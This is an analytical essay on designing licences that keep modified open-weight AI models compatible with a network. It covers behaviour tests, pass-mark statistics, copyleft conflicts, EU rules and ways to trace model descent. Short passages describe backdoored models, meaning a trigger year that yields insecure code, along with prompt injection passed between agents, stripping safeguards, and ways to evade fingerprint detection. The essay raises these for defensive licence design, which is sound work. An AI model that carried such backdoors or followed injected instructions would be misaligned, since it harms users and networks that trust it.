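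The terms for a copy of a model depend on its version. Llama 2's licence banned using its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone who distributes a model improved this way to begin its name with "Llama". A steward who reads only the newest licence could therefore misjudge the terms of an older model.

Duan and colleagues note that OpenRAIL-M, the variant for models, derives from Apache 2.0 and that its use restrictions conflict with version 3 of the GPL. Chae and colleagues also propose adapting Apache 2.0, by replacing its copyright notice with a model card, attaching a use policy and stating whether people may use outputs for distillation. Neither licence makes distribution depend on a test. Someone could remove every safeguard from an OpenRAIL model and still comply, as long as they kept the use restrictions attached.

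### Updates and remote control

One OpenRAIL clause comes closer to a network requirement. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 lets the licensor restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that violates the licence, and update the model electronically. Users must also make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

The licensor can exercise these powers only if it has some connection to the copy. If a company runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the licensor has no technical means of switching them off. The duty to update is also hard to apply to modified models. A hospital that has fine-tuned version 1 can't simply install version 2, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and check the result.

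A similar duty makes more sense for data. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, collected a large set of public code called The Stack and let programmers ask for their code to be removed. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone who downloads the set must agree to update their copy to the most recent usable version and to impose the same terms if they share it. Without the duty to update, withdrawn code would remain in old copies. A dataset is easy to replace, although replacing it does not change the models already trained on it.

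Both clauses require people to update a copy without changing the licence's terms. A compatibility licence should likewise treat corrections to the model separately from changes to the test, since a user who welcomes a corrected model might still object to a changed test.

### An illustrative licence with five duties

The following draft combines these precedents. It is an illustration in plain words, not the text of an existing licence.

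You may distribute a modified version of this model, or offer it as a service to others, provided that you:

1. **Keep the terms.** Give every recipient this licence, with nothing added or removed.
2. **Record the parent.** Name each model you started from, give a cryptographic fingerprint of its files and describe what you changed.
3. **Support the interface.** Before release, check that your version sends and receives messages in the format that the network has published.
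4. **Take the behaviour test.** Before release, test your version in every mode you offer and publish the scores. It passes if it fails no more than 10 of 500 items in each mode.
5. **Rename it or leave the network.** If your version fails the interface check or the behaviour test, give it a name that people will not confuse with the network's, state that it is incompatible and do not connect it to the network's services.

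The words "provided that" make the permission conditional on the duties, which Sun's agreement failed to do. This matters if copyright covers the weights. The duties to keep the terms and record the parent model apply even to a version that fails the compatibility test, so that people can still trace it. The duty to keep the terms also ensures that they are identical across the network.

A stricter draft would replace the fifth duty with a ban on distributing any version that fails. The options compare as follows.

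| Consequence of failing | Closest precedent | How the steward enforces it | What people can still do with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on distribution | The injunction that Sun won and then lost | Copyright, if it covers the weights; otherwise contract | Use it privately, or share it if they never accepted the terms |
| Loss of the name | The Java logo; the 1999 LaTeX licence | Trade mark law, supported by contract | Distribute it under another name |
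| Loss of network access | Section 6 of the GPL | The services refuse the connection | Run it alone or on another network |

Only a ban is meant to stop incompatible copies from spreading, but it relies on the most doubtful legal rights. Taking away the right to use a name is easier to enforce and leaves people free to experiment. Denying access to the network may not need a court, but it only matters if the network offers something valuable, such as a directory of tools or regular security fixes. A company that uses a model only to summarise its own documents would barely notice losing access.

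Section 6 of the GPL would clearly support refusing a model that sends malformed messages, but it offers less support for refusing one that fails a test of safeguards. A model that follows malicious instructions hidden in other agents' messages and passes them on harms the network's operation. A model that gives its own user instructions for making a nerve agent is dangerous, but the network may still work perfectly. A licence that denies network access to the second model goes further than the GPL and should include an explicit term for this.

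A drafter could combine the options by using the fifth duty for most failures and a separate ban for the most serious ones. A court could then strike out the ban alone.

### How reliable a pass mark is

A behaviour test samples what a model does, so luck affects the result. Suppose the steward draws 500 items at random from a large bank for each test. Some items in the bank are dangerous requests that the model should refuse, and others are ordinary requests that it should answer, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

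Let *p* be the model's true failure rate, the share of all the items in the bank that it would fail. If each item is an independent draw, the chance of at most 10 failures follows the binomial formula:

P(pass) = Σ C(500, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = 10.

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the model fails. The formula gives these results:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance that five independent releases all pass |
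|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 93.6% |
| 1.5% | 86.4% | 48.1% |
| 2% | 58.3% | 6.7% |
| 3% | 11.5% | Less than 0.01% |

The pass mark allows a failure rate of 2%. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% is within that limit but will still fail about one test in seven. If its developer publishes five updates of the same quality, each tested on fresh items, the chance that all five pass is 0.864⁵, or about 48%. The developer could easily lose the network's name through bad luck. To be fairly safe, it would have to aim for a failure rate of 1% or lower.

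A non-compliant model can also pass by chance. A model that fails 3% of items passes about one test in nine. If its developer may retake the test with new items, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.885⁵, or about 46%. The licence should therefore limit retakes or pool the results of all attempts.

A larger test reduces both errors. With 2,000 items and at most 40 failures allowed, the model with a 1.5% failure rate passes about 97% of the time, and the one with a 3% rate passes less than 1% of the time. The chance that five releases, each with a 1.5% failure rate, all pass rises to about 85%. Running 2,000 requests through a model is cheap, but judging the answers is harder.

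If an automated grader catches every real failure but also marks 1% of good answers as failures, a model with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail about 2% of items. Its chance of passing the 500-item test will drop from 99% to about 59%. The steward should have people check any failures that would change the result.

A single total can also hide the failures that matter most. If ten of the 500 items are about nerve agents, a model could give dangerous answers to all ten and still pass. The licence could allow no failures on such items, but ten items are too few to reveal an occasional failure. A model that fails 3% of these requests would pass all ten 74% of the time. The steward would need 99 such items to have a 95% chance of catching that model. But with 99 items, a model that fails only 0.5% of these requests would fail the test 39% of the time. No choice of numbers removes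 this trade-off between passing dangerous models and rejecting safer ones, so the steward has to decide which error is worse for each kind of item.

For inexact rebuilds, Hatta's rule is that developers state their tolerance and statistical test. The same rule suits tests of behaviour. A compatibility licence should fix the number of test items, the pass mark, the settings and the rule on retakes before anyone submits a model. Otherwise the steward could adjust them after seeing which models had failed.

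### Comparing each version with the original

A fixed pass mark applies equally to a first modification and a tenth. Some drafters may prefer to require that each new version be almost as good as its parent, because a developer can easily test the two side by side, but small losses can then add up over successive versions.

Suppose the original model fails 1% of items, and the licence lets each version's failure rate be up to half a percentage point higher than its parent's. If eight developers in succession each use the full allowance, the rate rises to 1.5%, then 2%, and eventually 5%. Every developer has complied, but the last model fails five times as often as the original. If the licence instead applied the same allowance relative to the original model, no compliant version could exceed 1.5%.

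Similarity rules have the same weakness. If each version must give the same answer as its parent on 98% of items, ten generations could change as many as 20% of the answers, even though no single developer changed more than 2%.

A licence that names the network's original release as the reference also gives merged models a clear standard. Otherwise, if one parent of a merged model were much weaker than the other, a developer could choose the weaker one for the comparison.

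The steward must therefore preserve the original weights and run each new test on them. If the original model does badly on a new test, either the model has a real fault or the test is poor, and the steward should determine which before requiring anyone else to pass it. Sun's duty to make its own new versions pass earlier tests provided a similar check.

### Who writes the test and when it changes

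Sun's Java tests were public, which did little harm because getting a virtual machine to pass a test of a feature usually means making that feature work. But a model can learn the answers to 500 published questions without becoming any safer. If the steward keeps every question secret, though, developers can't prepare for the test or challenge a bad question.

A workable compromise would be to publish the rules and a large practice set, but draw the test items from a hidden bank. If a model failed, the steward would show its developer the failed items and retire them. The developer could then object to a faulty item, as Microsoft could under its agreement with Sun, and the item would not count until someone independent of the steward had reviewed it.

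The steward also shouldn't be able to use the test against its rivals. A steward that sells the original model might design test items that only its own model answers well. A board that includes modifiers, users and outside safety researchers could approve new tests, and the steward's own releases should have to pass them under the same rules.

Tests will have to change as people discover new ways to misuse models. A licence can bind people to later requirements if its wording makes this clear. Microsoft objected to supporting the Java Native Interface because the interface did not exist when Microsoft signed its agreement with Sun. The trial court held that the agreement covered the interface, since the text referred to Java's interfaces "as modified by SUN during the term", and the appeals court accepted this reading.

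But Microsoft had negotiated limits on how often Sun could change the requirements and how quickly it had to respond. People who download a model can't negotiate, so the licence itself needs to contain such limits. Vendrov and Kozak's rule that the latest version always applies had no such limits, which helps explain their fear that it would deter developers.

The illustrative licence could handle changes in this way:

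- Its terms stay fixed for each release, and a developer may choose to adopt later terms.
- A new test applies only to versions released at least six months after the steward publishes it, and the steward may introduce at most two a year.
- A version that passed an earlier test may keep the network's name for two years. Its developer must then retest it or rename it.
- If someone finds a grave fault, the board may suspend the name sooner, but it must publish its reasons and hear an appeal.

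Permission to copy the model would stay in force, but permission to use the name would expire unless the developer renewed it. A company that had built a product on the model could keep selling the product under another name even if it disagreed with a new test.

The steward might also disappear, and if only the steward could run the test, nobody could pass it again. The LaTeX licence has a useful procedure for replacing an absent maintainer. If nobody can reach the maintainer for six months and there are no other signs of activity, someone else may publicly announce that they intend to take over, and may do so if nobody objects within three months. A maintainer who returns within three months of the change can reclaim the role.

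A model licence could use the same periods for choosing a new steward. In the meantime, developers could run the last published test themselves and post the full results. Someone would also have to hold the hidden items and the trade mark in trust, since a new steward would need both.

### Leaving connections to open protocols

Hatta would not use a copyleft licence to govern how AI systems connect. When a program loads a separate library as it runs, the two are combined only on the user's computer, and nobody distributes the combined work. Copyright has always dealt poorly with this case. It is even harder to apply when a model retrieves a document through a tool on another company's server, because neither side gives the other a copy of its software.

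Hatta's alternative builds on Mike Masnick's argument that open protocols should replace closed platforms in social media. Email works in this way. Anyone can write an email program that follows the shared protocol, and users of different programs can write to one another without their makers having signed a common licence. For AI systems, Hatta proposes four requirements:

1. A standards body maintains the specification, and no single company can change it alone.
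2. Users can move to another program without losing access to their tools.
3. Users control clear logs of which tools a model has called.
4. Tools carry machine-readable information about their licence and origin.

Hatta worried that Anthropic alone maintained the Model Context Protocol, but Anthropic had transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The transfer partly meets the first requirement.

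The argument is persuasive for the interface duty. A model that sends malformed requests will fail to use its tools, so its developer already has a reason to fix it. The licence can refer to a version of an open protocol and its public tests, so the steward need not invent a protocol or tests. If developers extended Hatta's fourth requirement from tools to models, it would also make parent models easier to record.

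An open protocol does not stop a powerful company from adding features that work only with its own products, as Microsoft did with Java. If enough programmers rely on those features, the common standard loses its value even though its text hasn't changed. A protected name would still help, because the standards body could reserve it for products that follow the specification, as Google has done in its compatibility agreements for Android.

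A protocol does not preserve safeguards either, because a model that helps with any request, however dangerous, can follow the Model Context Protocol perfectly. To ensure that its members behave safely, a network would still need the behaviour test and a way to deal with developers who ignore it.

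## Checking the effect on legitimate uses

The behaviour test is meant to catch people who remove safeguards, but it also applies to people who change a model for other reasons. The illustrative licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version or offers it as a service to keep the terms, record the parent model, check the interface, put the version through the behaviour test and rename it if it fails. Many of these people only want a model that fits on a phone or translates better.

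### Phones and translation

Suppose a volunteer shrinks the network's model to 4 bits per weight so that it runs on a phone. She has no duties unless she publishes the copy, in which case she must attach the licence, name the original and the rounding method, and run both checks. If the model writes 500 answers of 500 tokens each for the checks, one at a time and at 50 tokens a second, the computing takes about 83 minutes and costs less than $3 on a chip that rents for $2 an hour.

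Checking takes more work because one volunteer may publish many copies. Twenty fine-tuned versions at eight levels of precision require 160 tests. If each copy truly fails 1% of items and the automated grader wrongly fails 1% of good answers, about 66 of the tests will show more than ten failures. Someone will have to read about 13 flagged answers in each of those tests. At two minutes per answer, that is nearly 30 hours of work.

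An exception to the testing requirement is justified for quantised copies, because quantising a model by a fixed method gives the same file each time. Whoever releases a fine-tuned version could also test copies quantised by the common methods and publish the copies' fingerprints. A volunteer whose file matched a published fingerprint could rely on those tests. Someone who used a new method would still have to test the copy, since rounding can change a model's behaviour.

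A group that publishes an adapter for translating into Welsh should test the original model with the adapter attached. An English test could miss the main risk, which is that the model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Welsh. The group can't do the translation itself because the test items are secret. Translating 500 items of 30 words each at 15 cents a word would cost $2,250, which may be more than the group spent on training. The steward should pay for translation into widely used languages. For other languages, it could let adapters keep the network's name if they are labelled as tested only in English.

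People also combine adapters. Twenty adapters can form 190 pairs, so the licence should require tests only of the combinations a distributor offers.

The group may not need the licence's permission. Oracle sued Rimini Street, which supports Oracle's business software, over programs Rimini wrote to work with that software. In December 2024 a US appeals court held that a program is not a derivative work merely because it works with Oracle's software. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* explains that this is true even if the program works with nothing else. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, the new program must incorporate the original, literally or nonliterally. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so a steward would have to argue that the adapter copies the model nonliterally or rely on a contract with the group.

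### Hospitals and safety researchers

A hospital that fine-tunes the model on patient records for its own staff to use has no duties under the draft, so it needs no exception. If it gives a copy to a second hospital, it must describe the training, but a description such as "discharge letters from 2019 to 2024" would be enough. It does not have to hand over any records.

The duty to keep the terms is a bigger problem, since it would let the second hospital publish the model, which may have memorised passages about patients. Under the GPL, a distributor who cannot obey both the licence and another legal obligation may not distribute the work at all. A network licence could let hospitals share a model in confidence where privacy law requires this, because its main purpose is to keep copies compatible rather than to guarantee every recipient's freedom.

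The hospital must test the model before opening it to patients on its website. A medical model has to discuss fatal doses, which a general test may treat as dangerous. The hospital could easily rename the model, since patients probably don't know the original's name, but it would lose any security fixes delivered through the network's services. Separate test items for medical models would be better than exempting hospitals.

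A safety researcher may publish a dangerous model that passes the test. Suppose a researcher trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular year, so that others can practise finding the flaw. The researcher has no duties while the model stays private. Once published, the model may well pass because none of the 500 test items mentions that year, and it could then keep the network's name. The licence therefore needs an extra rule requiring anyone who knowingly plants a flaw to rename and label the model, whatever its score.

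The stricter draft bans the distribution of failing models, so researchers would need an exemption to share them. But anyone who removes safeguards can claim to be doing research. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it depended on how people share the model, for example only with named recipients who promise not to republish it.

### Hosted services and forks

A company that sells access to a fine-tuned version, with its own instructions and filters, must test the whole service in every mode it offers. It must describe its changes but can keep the weights and exact instructions secret, so the draft requires less disclosure than the AGPL.

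Frequent updates make compliance risky. A company that changes its service every week takes 52 tests a year. Even if its true failure rate is only 1%, half of what the pass mark allows, it has only about an even chance of passing them all. With four tests a year, the chance is about 95%. A reasonable exception would exempt small edits to the instructions, so that hosts have to test only every quarter and whenever they replace the weights. Hosts should still have to retest if an edit removes or weakens a safeguard.

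The company can't test instructions that its customers write later. Customers who use such instructions to build a product for the public should test that product, but those who use them only with their own staff should have no duty to test.

Other developers may reject the steward's decisions altogether. Suppose the steward adds test items about political persuasion, and some developers think these penalise honest answers. They can publish their version under another name and start their own network, though they will need their own test items, tool directory and security team. But the draft still requires them, and everyone who builds on their fork, to run the steward's test and publish the scores for every release, so nobody could fully leave the steward's control.

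This calls for a broad exception. Once a fork has a new name and has left the network's services, its developers should only have to keep the remaining terms, record the parent model and say that their releases are untested. Some people would use the exception just to avoid the test, but the draft already lets them publish a version that fails it, so the public would lose only the test scores.

### Merging with models under other licences

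A merge is the hardest case because the developer has to satisfy two licences. A developer who averages the network's model with one under Apache 2.0 can satisfy both with little difficulty by releasing the result under the network licence and keeping the notices that Apache requires.

If the second model is under the GPL, the developer cannot distribute the merge, because the network licence's duties would count as further restrictions, which the GPL forbids. Version 3 of the GPL permits a few additions, such as a requirement to mark modified versions as different from the original. A naming rule might therefore be acceptable, but compulsory tests would not.

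The steward could make an exception that lets people release such merges under the GPL alone, but someone could then combine 99% of the network's weights with 1% of a GPL model's and avoid every duty in the network's licence. The developer should instead ask the owners of the GPL model for separate permission, which may be impractical if there are many of them.

A model's stated licence may not reveal such conflicts. Duan and colleagues give the example of MixLoRA. It is licensed under Apache 2.0, but its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 on a dataset with a non-commercial licence. Someone who merged MixLoRA with the network's model might have to pass on Llama's terms, and the draft's ban on added terms would not allow that.

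### What Neo4j v. PureThink changes

The Neo4j case might seem to offer a way around the GPL's ban. Neo4j released a version of its database under the AGPL with the Commons Clause, which restricts selling the software. John Mark Suhy, who runs the company PureThink, removed the clause and redistributed the database under the plain AGPL, relying on section 7, which lets a recipient remove any "further restriction" from a program it covers.

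In May 2021 a federal trial court in California sided with Neo4j. The Open Source Initiative notes that the judge relied on his own opinion in an earlier case against related defendants. In 2022 an appeals court left a preliminary injunction against Suhy in place, but Software Freedom Conservancy's *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022) points out that the appeal did not cover the whole case and the decision set no precedent.

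The Conservancy also has the better account of why section 7 exists. Under version 2 of the GPL, some owners attached terms such as "not for commercial use" and then demanded money from users who had not noticed them. To stop this, the drafters of version 3 added the right to remove such terms. Richard Fontana, who was then legal counsel to the Free Software Foundation, remembers the same purpose. The Conservancy concedes that a drafter's intention does not override the text, but argues that the clause would have little meaning if it did not apply to the original owner, since section 10 already stops later distributors from adding restrictions.

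The background section of *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) repeats the rule that a user may remove a further restriction, but Software Freedom Conservancy reported in November 2023 that the trial court had again decided against its view. Suhy appealed. The Conservancy argued in a January 2025 brief that section 10 does not limit section 7, and that Neo4j should accept the consequences of adopting the entire AGPL. The Free Software Foundation (2025) filed a brief in March 2025 to correct what it called misstatements about the foundation and its licence.

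Even a complete victory for Neo4j would not help someone who wants to merge the network's model with another person's GPL model. The trial court read the ban on adding restrictions as binding only licensees, so the owner may add them. But anyone who merges the models is a licensee of the GPL model, so the ban applies to them on either reading.

A steward that used the AGPL with a compatibility clause could also lose the owner's position over time. The Conservancy found evidence that Neo4j had accepted code from outside contributors, which might make Neo4j a licensee of their work too. A steward would face the same objection if it copied other people's AGPL fine-tunes into its next official release. It would need those contributors to agree to the compatibility clause, or to give it wider rights, before using their work.

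### Where renaming is open source and a ban is not

Suhy's companies advertised their version as "100% open source". The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* reports that this was unlawful because the Commons Clause had created a different licence. A company that describes a model under the network licence as open source therefore takes a legal risk in the United States unless the licence meets the Open Source Definition.

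Five of the definition's ten rules matter most here.

| Rule | Draft that requires renaming | Draft that bans failing versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3: people may distribute derived works on the original terms | Met, if compulsory testing is not itself an obstacle | Broken |
| 4: a licence may require derived works to have a different name | Met | No help, since the rule covers names and version numbers, not whether people may release a work |
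| 6: no restriction on fields of endeavour | Probably met | Probably broken for fields that need a model the test would fail |
| 9: no restriction on other software | Met for copies, fine-tunes and merges; doubtful for distilled models | Same |
| 10: no dependence on one technology or style of interface | Doubtful, because the licence requires one message format | Broken if a version that uses another format cannot be released |

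Under the sixth rule, a ban could exclude a profession without mentioning it. A laboratory that develops antidotes to nerve agents may need a model that discusses how those agents work, and the behaviour test may count every such answer as a failure. With renaming instead of a ban, the laboratory can still share its model.

In another 2022 essay, the Conservancy argued that copyleft should not deal with moral issues that relate only tangentially to software. It was answering campaigners who wanted copyleft-style licences to enforce ethical conduct, as the Hippocratic License does. This objection is weaker against the draft, because a test of a model's answers relates more closely to the software than, say, a ban on customers who abuse human rights.

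The renaming draft would be much easier to defend if testing were optional. The licence could require people only to keep the terms, record the parent and avoid using the network's name without permission. The interface check and the behaviour test would move into a separate trade mark policy for those who wanted the name. This would probably satisfy the third and tenth rules, because someone who rejected the tests could still publish any version. It would also make most of the exceptions for phones, hospitals and forks unnecessary. But untested models would have no published scores, so users would know less about the models outside the network.

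### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Exempt providers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

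The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify. People must be able to use, change and distribute the model without paying. The licence may require them to credit the original developer and to use the same or comparable terms when they distribute the model or its derivatives, so ordinary copyleft terms don't disqualify a licence. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use don't qualify, and neither do those that forbid redistribution or impose extra limits on companies with many users. The guidelines allow some safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, as long as these are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

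The draft's duty to keep the terms fits this description, and a naming rule probably does too, because it helps people know who made a model. Compulsory testing is less certain to fit. A ban on distributing versions that fail the tests is riskier still, because it directly restricts modification and distribution. A steward could defend it as a safety term, but the guidelines make their allowance for terms about dangerous uses of a model, and the ban would apply whatever the recipient wanted to do. A developer who adopted the ban should plan to meet the documentation duties in case the exemption did not apply.

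The EU exemption and the Open Source Definition treat use restrictions differently. A licence with a narrow ban on using a model to attack power stations might still qualify for the EU exemption, but it would break the sixth rule of the Open Source Definition.

The exemption matters less to people who only modify a model. Under the guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The hospital and the group with the Welsh adapter would use far less than that, so they would not need the exemption.

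### Google's agreements against Android forks

A compatibility rule can also break competition law, even if it isn't in a licence. Google publishes the core of its Android phone system as open source, and anyone may fork it. But phone makers also wanted Google's Play Store, which is not open source. To get it, they had to sign "anti-fragmentation agreements", which barred them from selling any device that ran an Android fork Google had not approved, even one without Google apps.

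In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these agreements and two other practices, which concerned the installation of its search and browser apps. The Commission found that the agreements had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android, and so had denied rival apps and services, especially search engines, an important way to reach the market.

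Google argued that incompatible forks would damage Android as a whole. The Commission replied that Google could have required compatibility on devices with its own apps without preventing forks elsewhere. It also said Google had offered no credible evidence that forks would have technical failures or be unable to run apps.

In September 2022, the EU's General Court upheld the findings about the anti-fragmentation agreements. It rejected part of the case about payments to manufacturers and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and in June 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended that the court dismiss the appeal.

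Under the draft licence, the steward refuses network access only to the version that fails. The Commission said Google could impose a similar rule, that devices with its apps must be compatible. Suppose a company sells a certified medical assistant and also publishes an unfiltered model for novelists under another name. If the steward refused to connect the medical assistant because of the novelists' model, it would impose the same kind of restriction as Google's anti-fragmentation agreements.

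A new steward with a few hundred users could probably have such a rule legally, since the law that Google broke applies only to dominant companies. The legal risk would grow if most AI tools became available only through the network's directory, and especially if the steward sold models that competed with the forks. The steward would then need evidence that a refused model harmed the network, and it should not refuse one merely for being different. Even a steward that isn't dominant should be careful if rival companies sit on the board that approves the tests, because EU law separately forbids anticompetitive agreements between companies.

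### Which licences publishers choose

Few publishers use even ordinary copyleft licences for models. In October 2024, Duan and colleagues found that 1,968 of the 1,050,569 models on Hugging Face were under GPLv3 and 595 were under AGPLv3, together about 0.24% of the total.

Copyleft was also rare among the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026. Only 12 had a stated licence that was neither permissive nor accompanied by a use policy, so at most 2.4% could have been under the GPL or AGPL.

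The models that came with use policies, about a fifth of the sample, are more encouraging for a steward, because developers evidently accept some restrictions if the model is good enough. But most of these policies concern what people do with a model, and a company that already intends to obey the law can often comply without changing its plans. Having to run a test before every release would be more of a burden.

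Some publishers have moved to OpenMDW, a permissive licence written specifically for models. The Linux Foundation introduced it in 2025 and released version 1.1 in May 2026. Its single set of terms covers the weights, code, documentation and any data in a release. By the end of August, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) had found 48 groups of releases under the licence from 12 publishers. NVIDIA published 30 of them, so adoption by everyone else was still modest. The census left out copies that other people had quantised or mirrored, which would have exaggerated the licence's popularity.

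Publishers have good commercial reasons to prefer such terms. A large company may use hundreds or thousands of AI components, and its lawyers can approve a familiar licence once instead of studying each model's conditions. Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW, said it valued having one licence for all the materials in a release. NVIDIA presumably also gains when people run its models on its chips, so it has little reason to restrict who builds on them.

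Developers may choose a familiar licence even when it doesn't suit models. Duan and colleagues observe that OpenRAIL-M gave developers no option to forbid commercial use. Many who wanted that option chose a Creative Commons licence, although those licences don't work as intended for models. A network licence with several optional clauses might attract such developers, but each option would create another set of terms that people could not combine with the others.

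### Why Asahi Linux moved to the GPL

Asahi Linux, a project that makes the Linux operating system run on Macs with Apple's own chips, began switching from permissive to copyleft licensing in November 2026. It had generally used the MIT licence because, as its *Copyright policy* explained, permissive terms let other projects use its code without licence conflicts. It is now moving all its code to version 2 or later of the GPL.

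Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that outsiders had tried to "hijack our work" and make money from Linux on Apple's machines. Some had copied unfinished code from contributors' personal repositories without attribution, and others had rewritten it with language models to hide where it came from. The project said the MIT licence explicitly allowed this.

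The MIT licence already requires people who copy the code to keep the copyright notice. The GPL's real advantage is that a competitor who distributes a modified version must also share its source code. It may offer less protection against rewriting, because copyright protects the text of a program and not what it does, so a sufficiently thorough rewrite may infringe neither licence. Model publishers have the same difficulty with distillation.

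Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reports a comparison with Wine, a program for running Windows software on other systems. Wine moved from the MIT licence to the LGPL in 2002 because of concerns about closed forks and fragmentation. Copyleft can reduce fragmentation without a compatibility test, since the original project can adopt useful changes from its forks. This would be harder with models. A programmer can copy one repaired function into another version of a program, but a fine-tuned model usually has no separate piece like that to copy.

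Asahi's change also affects people who did nothing wrong. OpenBSD, a separate operating system with a permissive licence, relies on Asahi's startup program to run on the same Macs, and developers from the BSD projects have criticised the change. Both they and the people Asahi wanted to stop can keep using the versions already released under the MIT licence. Likewise, a publisher that put a new compatibility licence on a model could not withdraw the Apache licence from weights it had already released.

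## Detecting breaches and enforcing the licence

To enforce a compatibility licence, the steward first has to find the offending model and show that it descends from the licensed one. It then has to show that the licence covers what the model's publisher did, and work out who may sue. The steward has to do all this before it can ask for a correction, ask a hosting platform to remove the model, or go to court.

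### How well people follow simpler licences

Permissive licences have few conditions, but anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked whether people meet even this requirement. The researchers began with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a GitHub program that loads the model. In 28,724 of these chains, all three items had an MIT, Apache or BSD label. The researchers searched those items' files for the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

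| Item | Number checked | Had the full licence text | Had both text and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Programs | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both. Among the 2,104 cases examined in which a program used a model with complete documents, the program repeated the model's notice in only 121 (5.75%).

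The 5.75% figure probably overstates the number of breaches. A program that downloads a model by name when it runs contains no copy of the weights, so its author may not have to provide the notice. The missing licence texts are harder to excuse, but they mostly show carelessness by the publishers themselves, who then have little basis for complaining when others leave out the notice too.

GitHub users expect to find a licence file in every software project, whereas people who upload models to Hugging Face usually just name a licence in the model card. If Hugging Face refused uploads without a licence file, compliance with the duty to include one would probably rise far more than lawsuits could raise it.

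Nobody has comparable figures for use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found use restrictions in the licences of 12.1% of the almost 650,000 licensed models. It also studied 308 licences made with an online generator. Both studies measured how many people adopt such terms, not how many obey them, and the paper calls the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a company's code loads a model, but not that the company uses the model to spy on its staff.

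Breaches of a compatibility licence are easier to detect because they are often visible in the published model. Anyone can download a suspect model and run the interface check, and the steward can run the behaviour test without the publisher's help.

### Recovering missing records

The steward can run those tests only if it knows which models to test. *Permissive-Washing* reports that 29.6% of models on Hugging Face list the model they came from. Even those listings are often incomplete.

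*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes SemFin, a method for predicting missing model metadata. Most models come with a configuration file that software uses to load them. SemFin combines the names of the settings in this file, ignoring their values, with the tags on the model's page. People who adapt a model tend to change these settings in regular ways. They often remove general ones, such as the "temperature" that controls how random the answers are, and add others for a particular task. Classifiers trained on these patterns predict the missing entries.

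In tests on 317,133 models, SemFin predicted the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3%. It was then used to fill in missing licences and methods of reuse for 167,089 models. This raised the number of chains in which the licence could be followed from parent to child from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. Among the conflicts, the share in which someone had replaced a ShareAlike licence with a different one rose from 14.0% to 18.7%.

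A steward can use SemFin to decide where to look for breaches, but its predictions are poor evidence against a particular publisher. A predicted licence is a guess at what the uploader would have written, not proof of which terms apply. The method also relies on the uploader to name the parent model, so it can't identify an uploader who hides it.

### How a fingerprint shows descent

To expose a hidden parent, an investigator can compare the weights. Take one layer's table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights from each model and write each table as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*. Their similarity is

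Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If fine-tuning changes the weights by about 5% of their typical size, the similarity is still about 0.999. An equal average of two unrelated models has a similarity of about 0.71 to each of them. If the weights of unrelated models behaved like independent random numbers, luck would typically move the result only about 0.0002 away from zero. Real models have some structure in common, so an investigator should first measure pairs that are known to be unrelated.

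Comparing a model's weights with the original's gives strong evidence when it works. Heavy retraining weakens this evidence by moving the weights further from the original. Someone can also reorder the units inside a layer, which changes the positions of the weights but not the model's answers. Investigators can then look for properties that reordering does not affect, though this takes more work.

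If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't see the weights and have to rely on its answers. A developer can prepare for this by training the original model, before release, to give odd replies to a few secret prompts. With ten such prompts, each with a reply that an unrelated model would give one time in 1,000, the chance that an unrelated model matches at least three is about

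120 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.00000012,

or one in eight million. Fine-tuning could therefore erase seven of the ten replies and leave convincing evidence.

The developer must be able to prove that it chose the prompts beforehand, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of prompts on the day of release. Otherwise it could study a rival's model, collect its odd replies and claim to have planted them. Hosts can evade detection by filtering out strange prompts, and once the developer reveals a prompt in court, others can see which reply to remove.

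### Why most flags could be wrong

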